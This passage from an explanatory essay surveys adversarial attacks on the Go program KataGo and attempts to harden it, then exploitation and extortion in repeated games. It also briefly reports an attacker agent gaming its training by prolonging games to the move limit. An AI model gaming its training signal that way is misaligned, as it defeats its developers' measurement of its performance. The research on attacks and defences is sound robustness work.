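Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. He beat the passing attacker by more than 250 points in each of two games, according to the project's *Human games* page. The team also let the public play the cyclic attacker on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

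The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. The amateurs' wins may understate the attacker's strength, because its search was still predicting KataGo's replies when it played humans. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the attacker's skills transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting something specific to KataGo. A team with a more efficient training method might build a stronger Go program than KataGo with 14 per cent of the computing power, but that program would beat amateurs as well as KataGo.

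Gleave and colleagues found a similar loop among their robots, but those were mediocre players. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that results in real games fit a simple ranking more closely as players improve, which gave some reason to expect such loops to disappear at the top of a game like Go. Their own estimate of KataGo's strength relies on such a ranking. It links KataGo to human players through results between programs and ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four top professionals. This method is reasonable for comparing players that all learned to play well, but it would give a badly wrong estimate of the attacker's strength.

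### Other engines and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

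Human players transferred the attack much more successfully. After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine played without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo, the strongest program then available on the same online server. He lost the other game on points despite capturing the ring. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

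In *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, David Wu offers an explanation for the gap. He tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with large rings, and all of them misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo does. But the programs tend to play different moves before reaching such positions, and the attacker had trained only against KataGo's moves. Pelrine had learned the general idea and could adjust to each opponent.

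Timbers and colleagues provide independent evidence that programs of this type are exploitable. They used a similar method against AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when it had 800 visits. It is less clear that this version of AlphaZero was superhuman, since Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best.

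### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in layers. In each layer, a point mostly receives information from the points immediately around it, so information from the other side of a large group has to pass through many layers. Wu thinks the network learned to count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. For example, if a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west.

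This works when a group forms a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can come back around to stones it already includes. A ring with eight liberties might then appear to have sixteen or twenty-four, and look almost impossible to capture.

One participant in the discussion objected that KataGo correctly solves other problems about surrounded groups. Wu replied that this supports his theory, because the errors appear specifically when there is a large ring. If he edits a position to break the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded, the error usually disappears.

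In a similar test, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone so that a ring was no longer complete. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The clearest differences appeared in two or three of the 256 channels in the network's 26th layer (a channel is a set of activations covering the whole board). Versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions differed from older versions in the same channels. These channels are clearly connected to the error, but Wang and colleagues warn that the error may begin in an earlier layer.

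Wu's explanation also depends on rings being rare. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games. A method of counting that fails only on such rings would therefore almost never make KataGo lose a game in training, so training would do little to favour a more complicated method. Wu was over 70 per cent confident in this general account, which combines the limits of convolutional networks with the lack of examples.

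Later evidence counts against the first half of that account. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a strong Go program on a transformer, a type of network that isn't restricted to neighbouring points in this way, and cyclic attacks beat it too. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause. This fits the lack of examples, and self-play could also make the problem worse, because when a ring does appear, both players have the same blind spot and neither is likely to detect that the ring can be captured.

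### Average strength and worst-case strength

The attacker's win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the attacker plays Black and White equally often, the value of the game is a win rate of 50 per cent. The attacker's win rate of 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits therefore puts the bound at 0.473 wins per game, out of a possible 0.5. At 10 million visits, the bound is about 0.22.

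KataGo's losses are surprising because the opponent is so weak. High exploitability alone would not be surprising, since a perfect player would presumably beat every existing Go program almost every time. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

Gleave, McLean and colleagues conclude that an AI system's worst-case performance can be far below its average performance. Self-play mainly improves KataGo in positions that arise when it plays itself. Its record against strong opponents is weak evidence of how it plays in positions they never create. Some participants in *Go has been un-solved* questioned whether a program with this weakness still counts as superhuman. Others pointed out that humans needed a computer to find the strategy, and one person replied that chess players also prepare with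 computers. KataGo remains much better than any human who plays normally, but it may still lose to someone who has studied it.

Programmers had already fixed several other weaknesses in Go programs, but each fix required someone to know about the weakness first. These programs often misread ladders, long diagonal chases that beginners learn early, so Wu wrote separate code that detects them. He also added positions from a complicated opening to KataGo's training. Since December 2022 he has also added ring positions, but Tseng and colleagues found that newly trained attackers could still win.

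A weaker player can sometimes be harder to exploit. Partway through training, the cyclic attacker was beating later KataGo networks playing without search by targeting large groups that were short of liberties, while its win rate against one very early network was falling. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group, even though the network was no better at recognizing the trap. Such caution gives up points in ordinary games. A player that judged every group correctly would defend only when there was a real threat.

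## Can training make a competitive agent unexploitable?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions like those the cyclic attack creates. They wrote a set of ring positions by hand, based on the attacker's games, and started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from them. These games gave KataGo examples of what can happen to a large ring. When online players found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

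This is a form of adversarial training, in which an agent trains on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. After several hundred million training steps, the original attacker stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against a KataGo network from May 2023. The retrained attacker won 47 per cent of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move.

A defence's record against old attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against adaptive attacks, which are trained from scratch or trained further against the defended victim. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 configurations of one kind of learned attack. The strongest 5 per cent of configurations against each defence overlapped little with those against the others. These attacks distort what an agent observes instead of playing against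 it, but KataGo's results follow the same pattern.

### Three standards of robustness

Tseng and colleagues thought it should be easy to make an agent robust in Go. The programs are far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The game is zero-sum, so resisting an attacker doesn't inherently conflict with playing well against everyone else. People can also explain the cyclic attack to a novice and teach them to stop it.

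Exploitability alone doesn't capture what is wrong with KataGo. A copy of KataGo would win half its games against the original, so an attacker that wins 47 per cent does not raise the lower bound on exploitability above zero. The result is still worrying because the attacker is a terrible Go player and KataGo loses through elementary mistakes. Tseng and colleagues therefore use three other standards.

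A program is human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. In a hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer picks moments in a game and asks a person of ordinary skill to choose the move. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The word "deliberately" excludes beginners who save a group by accident, for example by rushing to capture stones that are already dead.

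Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more computing power per move than the victim. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because someone may find a training method that needs less. For a win rate of 50 per cent, it is at most the computing power used to train the victim, since repeating that training would produce an equal player.

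Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly a network improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Every defended network they tested needed more search to overcome its strongest attacker than to overcome its own copy.

### New attacks on KataGo's hardened networks

KataGo's December 2023 network had a full year of training on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues looked for a different weakness by starting a new attacker from an early checkpoint of the original attacker, saved before it had discovered rings. The new attacker won 91 per cent of games against the network at 512 visits, although they estimate that the network is superhuman from about 64 visits. Training the new attacker took 6 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

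In the gift attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and plans to capture one in return. But the superko rule forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker sets this up beside a group of its own that should be dead, and the gift provides the second eye the group needs to live.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 per cent. At move 206 it starts giving away pairs of stones, at first harmlessly. The pair it gives away at move 344 revives one dead group, and it loses the game by giving away another pair at move 366. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. David Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too, so the ring training probably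 did not create the weakness.

More search largely protects KataGo from the gift attack. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand when KataGo played without search, but his team's attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

The attacker also learned to exploit a loophole in its training by prolonging games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59 per cent of games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues cut the share to 22 per cent by counting these games as losses, then to zero by penalising them more heavily than any ordinary defeat.

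Rings still worked against the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues took the attacker that Wang and colleagues had retrained and trained it for several more months, regularly replacing its opponent with a newer KataGo network. The attacker then won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had closed off many of the alternatives.

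In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 per cent to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 per cent to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds a larger ring, against the May 2024 network. It won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against a victim that searches so much take a lot of compute. The new attacker also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 per cent for the previous attacker.

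Pelrine learned this attack more easily than the previous cyclic one. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The earlier attack had taken him more than 20 attempts against KataGo at only 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers devoted only a small share of training to attacks, and they fixed each weakness only after someone discovered it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process and use many more attacking games. They began with the 2022 KataGo network, which had not been trained on rings, and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the victim trained against a frozen attacker until its win rate levelled off, and then the attacker trained against the updated victim, now frozen. The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.

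The defence worked well against attackers the victim had already met. With 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the latest attacker. It also beat the earlier attackers, probably because games from every previous round stayed in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though the attackers otherwise played badly.

After the ninth round of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker once more. It won 59 per cent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512.

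They also trained two attackers that had no contact with the intermediate victims:

- One won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while it surrounds a ring. It then threatens to split the ring, and the victim plays a connecting move that lets the attacker capture everything. Capturing any of several exposed stones would have saved it.
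- The other won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. It begins by passing several times. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, it is unclear how this helps. A victim playing White could pass in reply and win at once on the extra points White receives, but a default setting in KataGo prevents this.

These two attackers failed at 4,096 visits, which suggests that the nine rounds gave some protection. But an attacker can also fail because its own training fell short. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred days of processor time before suddenly finding a strategy that worked. In the nine-round experiment, the victims from rounds five, six and eight seemed to resist the attackers trained against them, yet the final attacker beat all three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier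 attackers had probably got stuck in training.

The hardened network also became weaker at ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network it started from beat it in 66 per cent of games, a higher win rate than the final attacker's. This creates another loop, in which the original attacker beats the 2022 network, the 2022 network beats the hardened one, and the hardened one beats the original attacker.

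### Changing the network

Tseng and colleagues' third defence was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained it from scratch through self-play. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays about as well as the strongest professionals. It also won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a third page on the website. Its loss came in a complicated opening that has troubled other Go programs, and it won the rematch after its opponent agreed to avoid that opening.

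The original cyclic attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. That further training took less compute than training the transformer, but the attacker's total training took more than four times as much as the transformer's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that convolution does not cause the weakness, but weaker evidence about how little compute someone would need to train an attacker against a transformer from scratch.

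Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result for ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. They trained ResTNet and a purely convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original cyclic attacker 720 times from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker succeeded against the convolutional network in 70 per cent of games and against ResTNet in 24 per cent.

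The hybrid clearly reads these rings better. But Ju and colleagues did not train an attacker against it, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer had also done well against the original attacker before losing badly to a retrained one. The old attack's 24 per cent success rate therefore gives little idea how often one trained against the hybrid would succeed.

The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but attacking them would have required substantial changes to the team's software. KataGo has since released transformer networks as well, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. AI Sensei says these networks misread complicated fights less often, but its claim is about ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues' experiment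 suggests that a transformer trained mainly through self-play could still have trouble with rings.

### Why defending is cheap but attackers keep winning

The table below shows the win rate of a cyclic attacker trained against each defended network. The last column gives the training each attacker needed beyond that of the attacker it started from, measured in GPU-days. A GPU-day is one day of work by a single graphics processor.

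| Defended network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Extra attack training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 293 |
| After nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% | 1,005 |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 409 |

The defences made attacks harder. Against the 2022 network, the original attacker still won most games at 10 million visits. But the compute needed for a new attack did not rise steadily as KataGo's training continued. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days of extra training, less than 2 per cent of the roughly 18,400 GPU-days that had been used to train KataGo since December 2022. Most of KataGo's training in that period, however, went towards ordinary strength rather than defence.

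In the nine-round experiment, which gives a cleaner comparison, training the victims took 282 GPU-days in total and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Measured by compute per round, the defender has a large advantage.

Much of this advantage comes from the victim facing a frozen attacker, which repeats one strategy throughout each round of defence. That strategy is weak apart from a single trick, and the victim already plays Go extremely well, so it only has to learn to counter the trick. The attacker then has to find a mistake that the victim still makes, which takes far more games.

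But the attacker has an advantage. Once developers release a network, an attacker can train against it for as long as their compute budget allows. By then, the defender has finished the rounds of training that took little compute. The defender also has to remove every weakness, because an attacker needs only one.

The victims also seem to learn about each version of the attack separately. Across the nine rounds, the attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all, because capturing the stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring works every time. The victims, however, lost again after small changes. Rings can differ in so many ways that training the victims against one version at a time leaves many others for the next attacker to find.

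### Training against many opponents

Training a victim against a varied group of opponents might protect it better than training it against one attacker at a time. Czempin and Gleave tested this idea in 2022 in two games far simpler than Go. They trained a victim against a population of opponents that were all learning at once, then froze the victim and trained new attackers against it. The attackers needed more training to exploit this victim than to exploit one trained by ordinary self-play, and larger populations gave more protection, but the victims were still exploitable.

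DeepMind had already used a more elaborate population of agents to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. In this method, called league training, the main agents learn to play well against all the other agents, while exploiters train only to find weaknesses in the rest. The main agents then train against the exploiters, so the training includes adaptive attacks, but it protects the main agents only against weaknesses that the exploiters find.

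Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, makes this process more formal. It keeps a collection of policies, calculates an equilibrium in which players may choose only from that collection, and trains a best response to the resulting mixture. It then adds that response to the collection and repeats.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. If the collection contains only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next best response is scissors. Once the collection contains all three, the equilibrium is the even mixture, which has an exploitability of zero, so the process stops. Ordinary self-play could keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors.

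For Go, every step of PSRO would require training a best response. Judging by the attacks in the table, each best response might take hundreds of GPU-days or more to train, and nobody knows how many steps PSRO would need. A trained best response can also miss a weakness, as several attackers did in the nine-round experiment, so PSRO might stop while the victim was still exploitable.

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, trains through self-play with a reward that penalizes each player for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty damps the cycling between policies, so the two players settle on a stable pair, which becomes the reference for the next round of training. In two-player zero-sum games, the mathematical version of this procedure approaches a Nash equilibrium. A neural network can only approximate the procedure, so the guarantee does not carry over to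 the finished program. Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, so the method can at least run on very large games.

Dewey and colleagues used DeepNash's algorithm to train their Liar's Poker agent. In the two-player game with three digits per player, the agent won 44 per cent of 1,000 hands against an exploiter. It lost an average of 0.12 units a hand, out of a possible 1, with a standard error of 0.03. It won 48 of 100 hands against elite human players.

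This weakness is much smaller than KataGo's, and the exploiter won by a modest margin instead of causing a collapse. However, the game is far smaller than Go, and Dewey and colleagues did not train a comparable agent through ordinary self-play. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the agent's resistance came from DeepNash's algorithm.

Rudolph and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025, using the five games for which they could calculate exploitability exactly. Methods from PSRO's family did not outperform simpler reinforcement learning methods with well-chosen settings. Those games are far smaller than Go and involve hidden information, so the methods could rank differently in Go. But the comparison does not support the idea that an algorithm designed to find equilibria will produce a less exploitable agent in practice.

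### What might work better

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks, so they suggest looking for methods that need less. Latent adversarial training, for example, saves a great deal of computation by disturbing the activations inside the victim's network directly, instead of searching for moves that would cause the same disturbance. But some of these disturbances may never occur in a real game, and training the victim to withstand them could waste computation.

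*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, another method that takes little compute. It searches for varied situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent. These situations could serve the same purpose as KataGo's handwritten ring positions, and people would not have to think of them.

The variety of attacks used in training probably matters as much as the effort they take. In the nine-round experiment, each attacker started from the previous one, and all of them used rings. The gift attack came from an attacker that started at an earlier checkpoint, before it had learned about rings. Nine more rounds of the same procedure might have produced only more ring attacks, without fixing the gift weakness.

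The other proposal is to make victims learn more from each attack. This addresses the problem more directly, since a program that could handle rings in general would not need an example of every kind. But Tseng and colleagues do not have a method for doing this. The May 2024 network and the nine-round network had both trained on many kinds of ring and still lost to new ones.

Finally, a victim could keep learning after its release, so attackers would not face a frozen opponent. This could help an online service that keeps its network private and can detect someone playing thousands of strange games. It would help KataGo much less, because anyone can download a KataGo network and privately train an attack against a frozen copy. The live version could not learn from the attack until the finished attack had beaten it.

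## Must an agent that cooperates be exploitable?

Nine rounds of training against attackers left KataGo's network weaker at ordinary Go, but Tseng and colleagues note that this tradeoff isn't necessary in a zero-sum game. A perfect player would win from every winnable position, against any opponent. But Gleave and colleagues warn that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative settings such as driving. Both remarks are right because "optimal" means something different in each kind of game.

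In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent but, as *StratFormer* notes, it isn't tailored to a weak one. A player who uses it gives up only the extra winnings available against weak opponents, such as the 0.25 points a round that always playing paper earns against a rock-heavy player in rock-paper-scissors.

In a mixed-motive game, an agent that protects itself from exploitation can lose the benefits of cooperating with good partners. For example, driving through green lights without slowing down is the best policy when everyone else stops at red, but it lets the rare driver who is willing to run a red light force others to brake or crash. A driver who stops at every green light avoids that danger but holds up everyone behind. The best policy therefore depends on who else is on the road.

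### One round and many rounds

An agent that cooperates with any positive probability p in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is exploitable, unless the players can read each other's programs before they move. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent gets 0 against a defector when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so it averages 1 − p. The defector averages 1 + 4p. If the agent cooperates one time in ten, it averages 0.9, which is below its security value of 1, and the defector averages 1.4.

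Repetition can limit exploitation because the agent can respond to defection. Over 100 rounds against a constant defector, an always-cooperator earns 0, tit-for-tat earns 99, and the security value is 100. Tit-for-tat falls one point short of the security value because it cooperates in the first round, and it would still fall only one point short over 10,000 rounds.

A cleverer opponent can't push tit-for-tat any lower. To exploit it a second time, the opponent must first cooperate in a round when tit-for-tat is defecting, because otherwise tit-for-tat won't cooperate again. Tit-for-tat gets 5 points in that round, which more than makes up for the 0 it gets when the opponent next defects. So it earns at least 99 against anyone, one point less than the 100 that constant defection guarantees. It risks that point by cooperating in the first round, before it knows whether its partner will cooperate.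 If the partner is another tit-for-tat player, each earns 300, while a constant defector would have earned 104 from the same partner.

All this assumes that nobody plays the wrong move by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players does, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round. A second accident may restore cooperation, or it may tip them both into mutual defection, which lasts until there is a third. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, which reviews the tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous, singles out such mistakes as a particular weakness. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, so each player averages

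(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline, since the long-run average is the same for any error rate above zero.

A common fix is to have the agent play tit-for-tat but answer a defection by cooperating with probability one third. A run of retaliation then lasts three rounds on average, counting the mistake that started it, and when mistakes are rare the average payoff returns to nearly 3.

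The agent can forgive up to a third of defections without letting its partner gain by cheating. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 3 points in the next round if the agent retaliates. If the agent retaliates two times in three, the expected loss is also 2 points, so the partner gains nothing.

Against a constant defector, however, the forgiving agent averages only two thirds of a point a round, because it gets 0 each time it forgives. Over 100 rounds it earns 66 points to tit-for-tat's 99, and the gap keeps growing with further play. The defector averages 2.33 points a round, compared with 1 against tit-for-tat. The table gives long-run averages per round when mistakes are rare.

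| Agent's policy | Against a constant defector | With a tit-for-tat partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Always-defect** | 1 | 1 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 0 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 2.25 |
| **Forgiving tit-for-tat** | 0.67 | 3 |

Forgiveness gains 0.75 points a round with a decent partner who sometimes defects by mistake and loses 0.33 points a round with a constant defector. If these are the only two kinds of partner, an agent should forgive when more than about 31 per cent of them are decent. In a 200-round game without mistakes, one cooperative partner in 397 was enough to justify tit-for-tat over constant defection. Forgiveness requires a much larger share because it loses points to a defector throughout the game, while tit-for-tat loses only one.

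Part of the difficulty is that an agent needs to remember more than one round to tell an accidental defection from a habitual one. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search through deterministic strategies that use the last three rounds. A tiny fraction were "friendly rivals", which sustain cooperation with copies of themselves despite rare mistakes and never let an opponent earn more than they do in the long run. Against a constant defector, such a strategy must settle into defecting too, so it avoids the steady loss that forgiving tit-for-tat suffers.

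That is a better guarantee than either form of tit-for-tat offers, but it holds only with certain partners. A guarantee of not being outscored is also weak, since two players who defect forever have equal scores. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse conditions.

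### What a learning agent can guarantee

The strategies so far follow rules written in advance for one game. An agent that learns as it plays needs a more general standard, and the traditional one is regret. Regret is the amount the agent would have earned by always playing the best single action against the opponent's actual moves, minus what it did earn. A no-regret learner drives its average regret to zero.

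No-regret learning works well as a defence in zero-sum games. In the long run the learner averages at least the value of the game, and an opponent's total winnings beyond that value can't exceed the learner's regret. *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that a far-sighted opponent who knows the learner's update rule can win some of the surplus this limit allows. In randomly generated games, an opponent who alternates between strategies very probably earns a surplus that grows at least in proportion to the learner's step size times the number of rounds. Learners commonly set the step size in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. A game four times as long then gives this opponent about twice the total surplus, but half as much per round.

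In the prisoner's dilemma, the same standard rules out cooperation. Suppose an agent and a tit-for-tat player cooperate for 100 rounds and earn 300 points each. Defecting against those 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the agent has a regret of 200. But if the agent had always defected, tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first round, and the agent would have earned only 104. Powers and Shoham point out in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that the only way to satisfy the standard against tit-for-tat is to defect every time. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) describes several attempts to define a regret that takes opponents' reactions into account, and finds them either inapplicable to repeated games or too hard to compute.

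Powers and Shoham propose three requirements instead:

- **Targeted optimality.** Against any opponent from a class chosen in advance, the agent earns nearly as much as a best response would.
- **Compatibility.** With a copy of itself, the agent earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. (One equilibrium improves on another if somebody gains and nobody loses.)
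- **Safety.** Against anyone at all, the agent earns nearly its security value.

All three requirements concern the average payoff per round, and the agent must meet them with high probability after a limited period of learning. Powers and Shoham's first algorithm targets opponents who draw every move from the same distribution, regardless of earlier moves. It experiments for a while, settles on the strategy that seems to work best against its opponent, and switches to the safest available policy whenever its average payoff drops too low. The time it needs grows with the cube of b/ε, where b is the largest difference between payoffs and ε is the shortfall its user will tolerate. Halving the tolerated shortfall therefore multiplies the time by eight.

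Tit-for-tat falls outside that target class because its moves depend on its partner's. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham extend the approach to opponents who react to the last k rounds. Their new algorithm, Manipulator, can propose an outcome that gives both players more than their security values, play its own half, and punish a partner who doesn't play the other half. This conditional cooperation gave Manipulator the highest self-play score of any algorithm they tested.

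Even the extended version has to exclude some opponents, because no learner can do as well as possible against both an always-cooperator and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. The best response to the always-cooperator is constant defection, worth 5 points a round, and the best response to grim trigger is constant cooperation, worth 3. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting, and if the partner is playing grim trigger, the agent gets 1 point a round from then on.

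Powers and Shoham suggest either leaving unforgiving opponents out of the target class or judging the agent by what it could still earn after its experiments. The experiments are also slow, since the number of histories to try grows exponentially with the opponent's memory. If the agent chooses between two actions, an opponent that reacts to the agent's last ten moves can respond to 1,024 different histories.

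Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, extended the requirements to games with any number of players, where an agent's security value is calculated as if all the others conspire against it. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010) reports only one previously known algorithm, from that same work, that meets all three requirements in every repeated game when the target class consists of opponents that react to recent history. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) shows that the target class cannot always include every adaptive partner, because in some repeated games no learner can reliably cooperate with all of them.

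An agent can therefore cooperate with a useful range of partners and still get almost its security value from everyone else. But such an agent can still be bullied. Powers and Shoham's tests included a "bully", which commits to the strategy whose best response suits the bully most and waits for the other side to give in. Their first algorithm always gave in, so the bully got the better outcome in games such as Chicken.

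### Exploitation above the security value

Giving in can be the best response. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that turn this into a precise form of extortion. An extortioner remembers only the previous round, yet it can force its own gain above 1 point a round to be a fixed multiple of the victim's. With a multiple of three, the long-run averages satisfy

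extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (victim's score − 1),

whatever the victim does.

One strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and the victim defected, 7/26 after it defected and the victim cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection.

Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants, but there is a shorter way to see it. Over a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. Let CC be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, CD the share in which only the extortioner does, and DC the share in which only the victim does. The extortioner stops cooperating after 2/13 of the CC rounds and half of the CD rounds, and it starts again after 7/26 of the DC rounds. Setting the two totals equal and multiplying by 26 gives

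4 · CC + 13 · CD = 7 · DC.

The payoffs produce the same equation. The extortioner's gain above 1 is 4 points less than three times the victim's in a CC round, 13 points less in a CD round, and 7 points more in a DC round. In mutual defection, both gains are zero. The shortfalls and excess cancel on average, so the three-to-one rule holds. The victim can change how often each outcome occurs, but can't stop them from canceling. Press and Dyson also show that the victim can't escape the rule by using a longer memory or changing strategy quickly.

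The victim's choices still affect the players' combined score. If it always defects, both players end up with 1 point a round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the victim averages 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. Those are the highest averages either can get under this strategy, so a victim that cares only about its own score should always cooperate.

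Learning makes this exploitation worse. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a multiple of five against victims that changed their strategies in small steps, each of which raised the victim's own score. In every run, the victim ended up cooperating fully, averaging 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. The extortioner benefits from how the victim learns. Opponent shaping uses the same idea, training an agent to influence what others learn.

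The victim earns 1.91 points a round, well above its security value of 1, and its play is a best response to an extortioner that never changes strategy. It passes the tests of safety and targeted optimality, but its opponent still takes three quarters of the two players' combined earnings above 1 point each. Mutual cooperation would have given the victim 3 points a round. A player can therefore be exploited even while it earns more than its security value.

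If the extortioner might change its strategy, the victim has a reason to refuse. Tit-for-tat refuses automatically, because it forces the two long-run scores to be equal, and the only equal scores that fit the three-to-one rule are 1 and 1. Refusing lowers the victim's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An extortioner that notices the refusal may offer better terms, but one that has fixed its strategy never will. There is a limit to how much the extortioner can demand in any case, because as the multiple rises, the victim's best score falls towards 1 and it has less reason to cooperate.

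DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, built this kind of refusal into a learning algorithm called LAFF. They illustrate the problem with Chicken, where each player can yield or dare:

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Dare** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

A bully dares every round. An ordinary learner finds that its best reply is to yield, which earns it 0.25 a round. This is also its security value. If the two took turns daring, each would average 0.625 a round.

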